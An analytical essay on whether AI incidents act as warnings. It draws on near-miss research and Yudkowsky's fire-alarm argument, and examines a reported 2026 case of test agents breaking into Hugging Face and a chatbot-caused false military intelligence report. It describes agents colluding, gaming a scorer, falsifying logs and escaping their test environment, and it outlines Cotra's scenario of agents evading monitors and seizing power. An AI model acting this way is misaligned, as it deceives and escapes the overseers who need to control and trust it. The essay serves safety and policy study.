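Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat a lucky escape as a warning or as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager, short of time, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. One group read that the spacecraft worked. Another read that the flaw caused a problem but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. A third read that the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

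The manager made the same decisions in every version, and only luck separated the near miss from the failure. Participants still rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and considerably lower after the failure. An organisation that rewards people this way will promote managers who were merely lucky.

In a second set of studies, participants decided whether a Mars rover should keep driving when a dust storm was likely. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms unharmed took more risks than those who knew nothing about earlier storms. Some of the extra risk-taking could be sensible, since surviving a storm is evidence that storms are survivable. But Dillon and Tinsley found that the same probability of failure felt less dangerous to these participants, even when they had not lowered their estimate of it.

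Follow-up studies suggest that the effect depends on how people see the near miss. In experiments about hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, reported in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more if they saw it as one that almost happened. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar pattern among American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Safety improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that had looked harmless. Because these studies share authors, they are weaker support than independent replications would be.

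### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. If people in groups of three had acted independently at that rate, someone would have reported it in 98 percent of the groups, but someone did in only 38 percent. Of the participants who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reported it.

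People in the room were checking whether anyone else looked worried, and everyone looked calm because they were all doing the same. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it solves this problem. Smoke is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but once the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He predicted that no event would do this for artificial general intelligence, and that people would keep waiting for a sign that made worry respectable, which would come only at the end, if at all.

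Two incidents in 2026 tested his prediction. In one, AI agents worked against the wishes of the people who ran them, and in the other, somebody trusted an ordinary chatbot too much.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. With the help of AI, they examined about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had exchanged.

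OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found a way to contact one another. About 1,200 joined an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

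The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. At least one declined to join in. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, that agent reasoned that the others' actions were malicious.

Three barriers failed. The agents were not isolated from one another or confined to their test environment, and nobody stopped them for days. OpenAI's technical report also describes two earlier signs. In May agents had used internal software in unexpected ways to communicate, and in early July they had compromised the same software and caused an outage. The test that led to the break-in started within days of that outage. This would closely resemble the O-rings case if staff had noticed both events and judged them acceptable, but if they hadn't yet understood the events,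 the failure was in detection.

It is harder to say which safeguards worked. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, but METR doesn't know why so many ended together. The written record mostly survived. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records METR examined, all on a small scale, but METR saw no sign that they had managed to alter older logs. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. That is somewhat reassuring about its customers' agents, but companies usually test their most dangerous models before release, often without those safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that models become more capable of complex attacks when developers remove such restrictions.

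In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, described the larger accident this might foreshadow. In her scenario, agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, compromise the systems meant to catch them, recruit newer and stronger models, and gradually come to control how the company develops AI. By then governments and armies might depend on those models, and the agents could seize power. She thought AI would probably be capable of the first step within six months of the report, by about the end of February 2027.

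Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. This is her impression, and nobody has a way to measure the distance. The July agents lacked several things a takeover would need. They had no plan beyond their test, made little effort to hide from human investigators, and didn't control the training of later models. Still, each of these gaps could close, and Cotra points out that the agents were already deceiving an automatic judge and could have tried to deceive people instead.

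One reader of her post offered the simpler explanation that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that talking to one another, hiding information and influencing the scorer were all useful for it. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't just run the test on computers with no internet connection. On this reading, the incident is evidence of careless engineering and has no bearing on superintelligence.

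Carelessness explains why the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company when they had the chance. The simpler account of their motives is plausible and fits METR's findings, but it is only mildly reassuring because Cotra's larger accident doesn't require hatred of people or a wish for power. Agents that would do almost anything to get a good score might resist correction for the same reason. The incident is strong evidence that current training can produce such agents, but much weaker evidence about whether they could defeat people who were watching for them.

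Sceptics also tend to dismiss the later steps as requiring something like magic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander recalls that people once said AI would be dangerous only if companies could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which they then obtained by ordinary means. His example is a fair reply to anyone who treats a step as impossible without saying why, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps are likely.

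### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that its author, an analyst at a special operations command, had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage from the CNN story, including one source's statement that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

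The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

The analyst's own checking failed first, followed by whatever review the report should have had before it reached forces across the military. The barrier that held was a late human check, with very little time to spare. The larger accident that could have followed was a war between two nuclear powers. If there was a one in five chance that officials would miss the error, a one in ten chance that a boarding would then lead to shooting, and a one in a hundred chance that shooting would lead to nuclear war, the chance of nuclear war was one in 5,000. That is high enough for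 the second of the three grades that American nuclear regulators give near misses. These probabilities are guesses, and if all three were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the chance would be about one in 185 or one in 135,000.

The argument for ordinary carelessness is much stronger here than for the break-in. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* treats the error as a familiar fault of chatbots, especially older and cheaper ones. Governments can also make this mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients.

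The ship incident is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would turn against people, but it is relevant to the risk of a war started by a false report, because AI can change how often such reports occur. If a military produces ten false reports a year that could start a war, and officials catch each with 99 percent reliability, there is about a 10 percent chance each year that one gets through. If analysts using AI produce a hundred such reports a year and the checks stay just as reliable, the chance is 63 percent. In practice the checks would probably get worse, since the same officials would have ten times as much to read. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions analysts who warn that careless use of AI in defence could lead to catastrophic miscalculation.

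### What had followed by December

OpenAI called the break-in "an important moment for AI safety" and promised a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The day before, OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions about the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. In an interview for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

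OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, which gave the public a better account than the company's first announcement. Early coverage, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said the models had broken in to steal answers. Cotra had assumed so too, and she lists this among five things she got badly wrong before she saw the records. But OpenAI set the conditions for METR's inquiry. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or a later compromise of its own computers. A critic on LessWrong wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs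 caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it.

OpenAI's clearest change was to its monitoring. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could evade it. When the testing began, OpenAI also wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In October, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Taken literally, that rule would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model used in the July test, though OpenAI may monitor weaker models in other ways.

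Governments were slower to act. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the European Union's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

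Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

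Within four days of the report about the ship, three senior Democratic senators responded with a letter asking the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated maps in a strike on Minab, in Iran. They asked whether there had been other failures that the public hadn't heard about, and criticised a Defense Department strategy that, in their view, treats safeguards as obstacles to adopting AI quickly.

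### Eight conditions for an effective warning

A framework published in 2026 sets out eight conditions under which a warning shot will lead to an adequate response. The people who proposed it want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, so by an adequate response they mean one that restrains development enough to prevent a catastrophe. They did not apply the framework to these two incidents, so the verdicts in the table are this report's own attempt to do so.

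| Condition | What it requires | Hugging Face break-in | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Met | Met, if the sources are right |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent the larger harm | Probably met | Met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Partly met, as nobody was hurt | Partly met, as nobody fired |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to create a shared moment | Met | Weak, as the public heard months later |
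| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Met, even for an investigator | Weak, as chatbot errors are familiar |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Met | Partly met, as people also blame the analyst |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Mixed | Weak |
| Response availability | A suitable policy is ready and has well-placed advocates | Partly met | Met for better checking |

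The break-in came closest to failing the condition about backlash. The attack alarmed people, but it also gave them a reason to want stronger AI for defence. OpenAI argued that models with hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, and Delangue wanted every defender to have broad access to AI. Both may be right about security, but if people respond to every warning by building more capable AI for protection, they won't slow down.

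The framework is meant to restrain AI, so it treats backlash as essential. Someone who thinks better containment and monitoring would be enough can drop this condition, and the break-in then looks like a fairly effective warning. Much of the disagreement over whether the response was adequate therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the next generation of AI will be.

A list of eight conditions can also make a warning look less likely to succeed than it is. If a warning had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all eight only 17 percent of the time. But the conditions tend to go together, since a sudden event is usually also a surprising one. There may also be several warnings. If five independent warnings each had a 17 percent chance of success, there would be about a 60 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Near-miss research is a reason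 to doubt that warnings are independent, because a second break-in that hurts nobody will surprise people less than the first.

Even great harm does not guarantee a response. COVID-19 caused somewhere between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, but the framework's proponents point out that governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. They think it quite plausible that no AI warning shot will produce an appropriate response, and they think policymakers should act without waiting for a warning shot.

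### Did the warnings meet a shrug?

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that hardly anyone cared about the ship. He argues that politicians and the technology industry were so preoccupied with rogue AI that they ignored a danger they could describe in detail, an incident between nuclear powers in which a human analyst supervised the AI throughout. The responses support a milder version of his complaint. The ship incident drew much less public action than the break-in did, although its path to mass death was easier to trace. But senators demanded investigations within days, so Biddle overstates the neglect. He also goes too far in suggesting that the incident could have caused human extinction, since that would have required the check to fail, the boarding to turn violent, and the violence to escalate into an enormous nuclear war.

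The response to the break-in was closer to a "shrug" in the first week than in the months that followed. In July, a Platformer column argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed more incidents, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his widely read warning. By late September, Biddle was describing a "global panic", with proposals in Congress to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI and to halt its development.

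This sequence supports Yudkowsky's account of how people react. After the break-in, many people waited to see whether others were alarmed. That changed partly because insiders said openly that they were frightened, which made it easier for everyone else to say so. But the sequence counts against his prediction that there would be no fire alarm for AI, because something fairly close to one did sound. A fire alarm works because people have already agreed to leave the building when they hear it, and by December 2026 there was no such agreement about AI. Some people wanted a halt, others better monitoring, and others more AI for defence.

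The responses also differ in whether they would have stopped the July attack. Monitoring probably would have, if it had covered the models in that test and somebody had been ready to act on an alert. A kill switch would have helped only after someone noticed the problem, and the agents had been exchanging messages for days. California's lawsuit could make carelessness expensive, but a court may take years to decide it. The Paris Call would have changed little, because the attack happened before anybody could have shared an alert about it.

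The speed of the response also matters. California sued four months after the attack, and the European investigations would start about a month after that. If the length of task that AI can manage was still doubling every four months, as the AI Futures Project estimated in April, it had doubled by the time California sued. This delay should alarm anyone who accepts Cotra's six months, but someone who expects the next dangerous step to take ten years can regard it as normal for courts and regulators.

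Later incidents will show whether people are learning or getting used to the danger. If another group of agents escapes from a test, attacks nobody and leaves complete logs, a company could truthfully report that the outcome was milder than in July. NASA's engineers could have made similar statements about many of the damaged O-rings. A regulator who wants to avoid NASA's mistake should judge every escape against the original requirement that agents stay inside the test.
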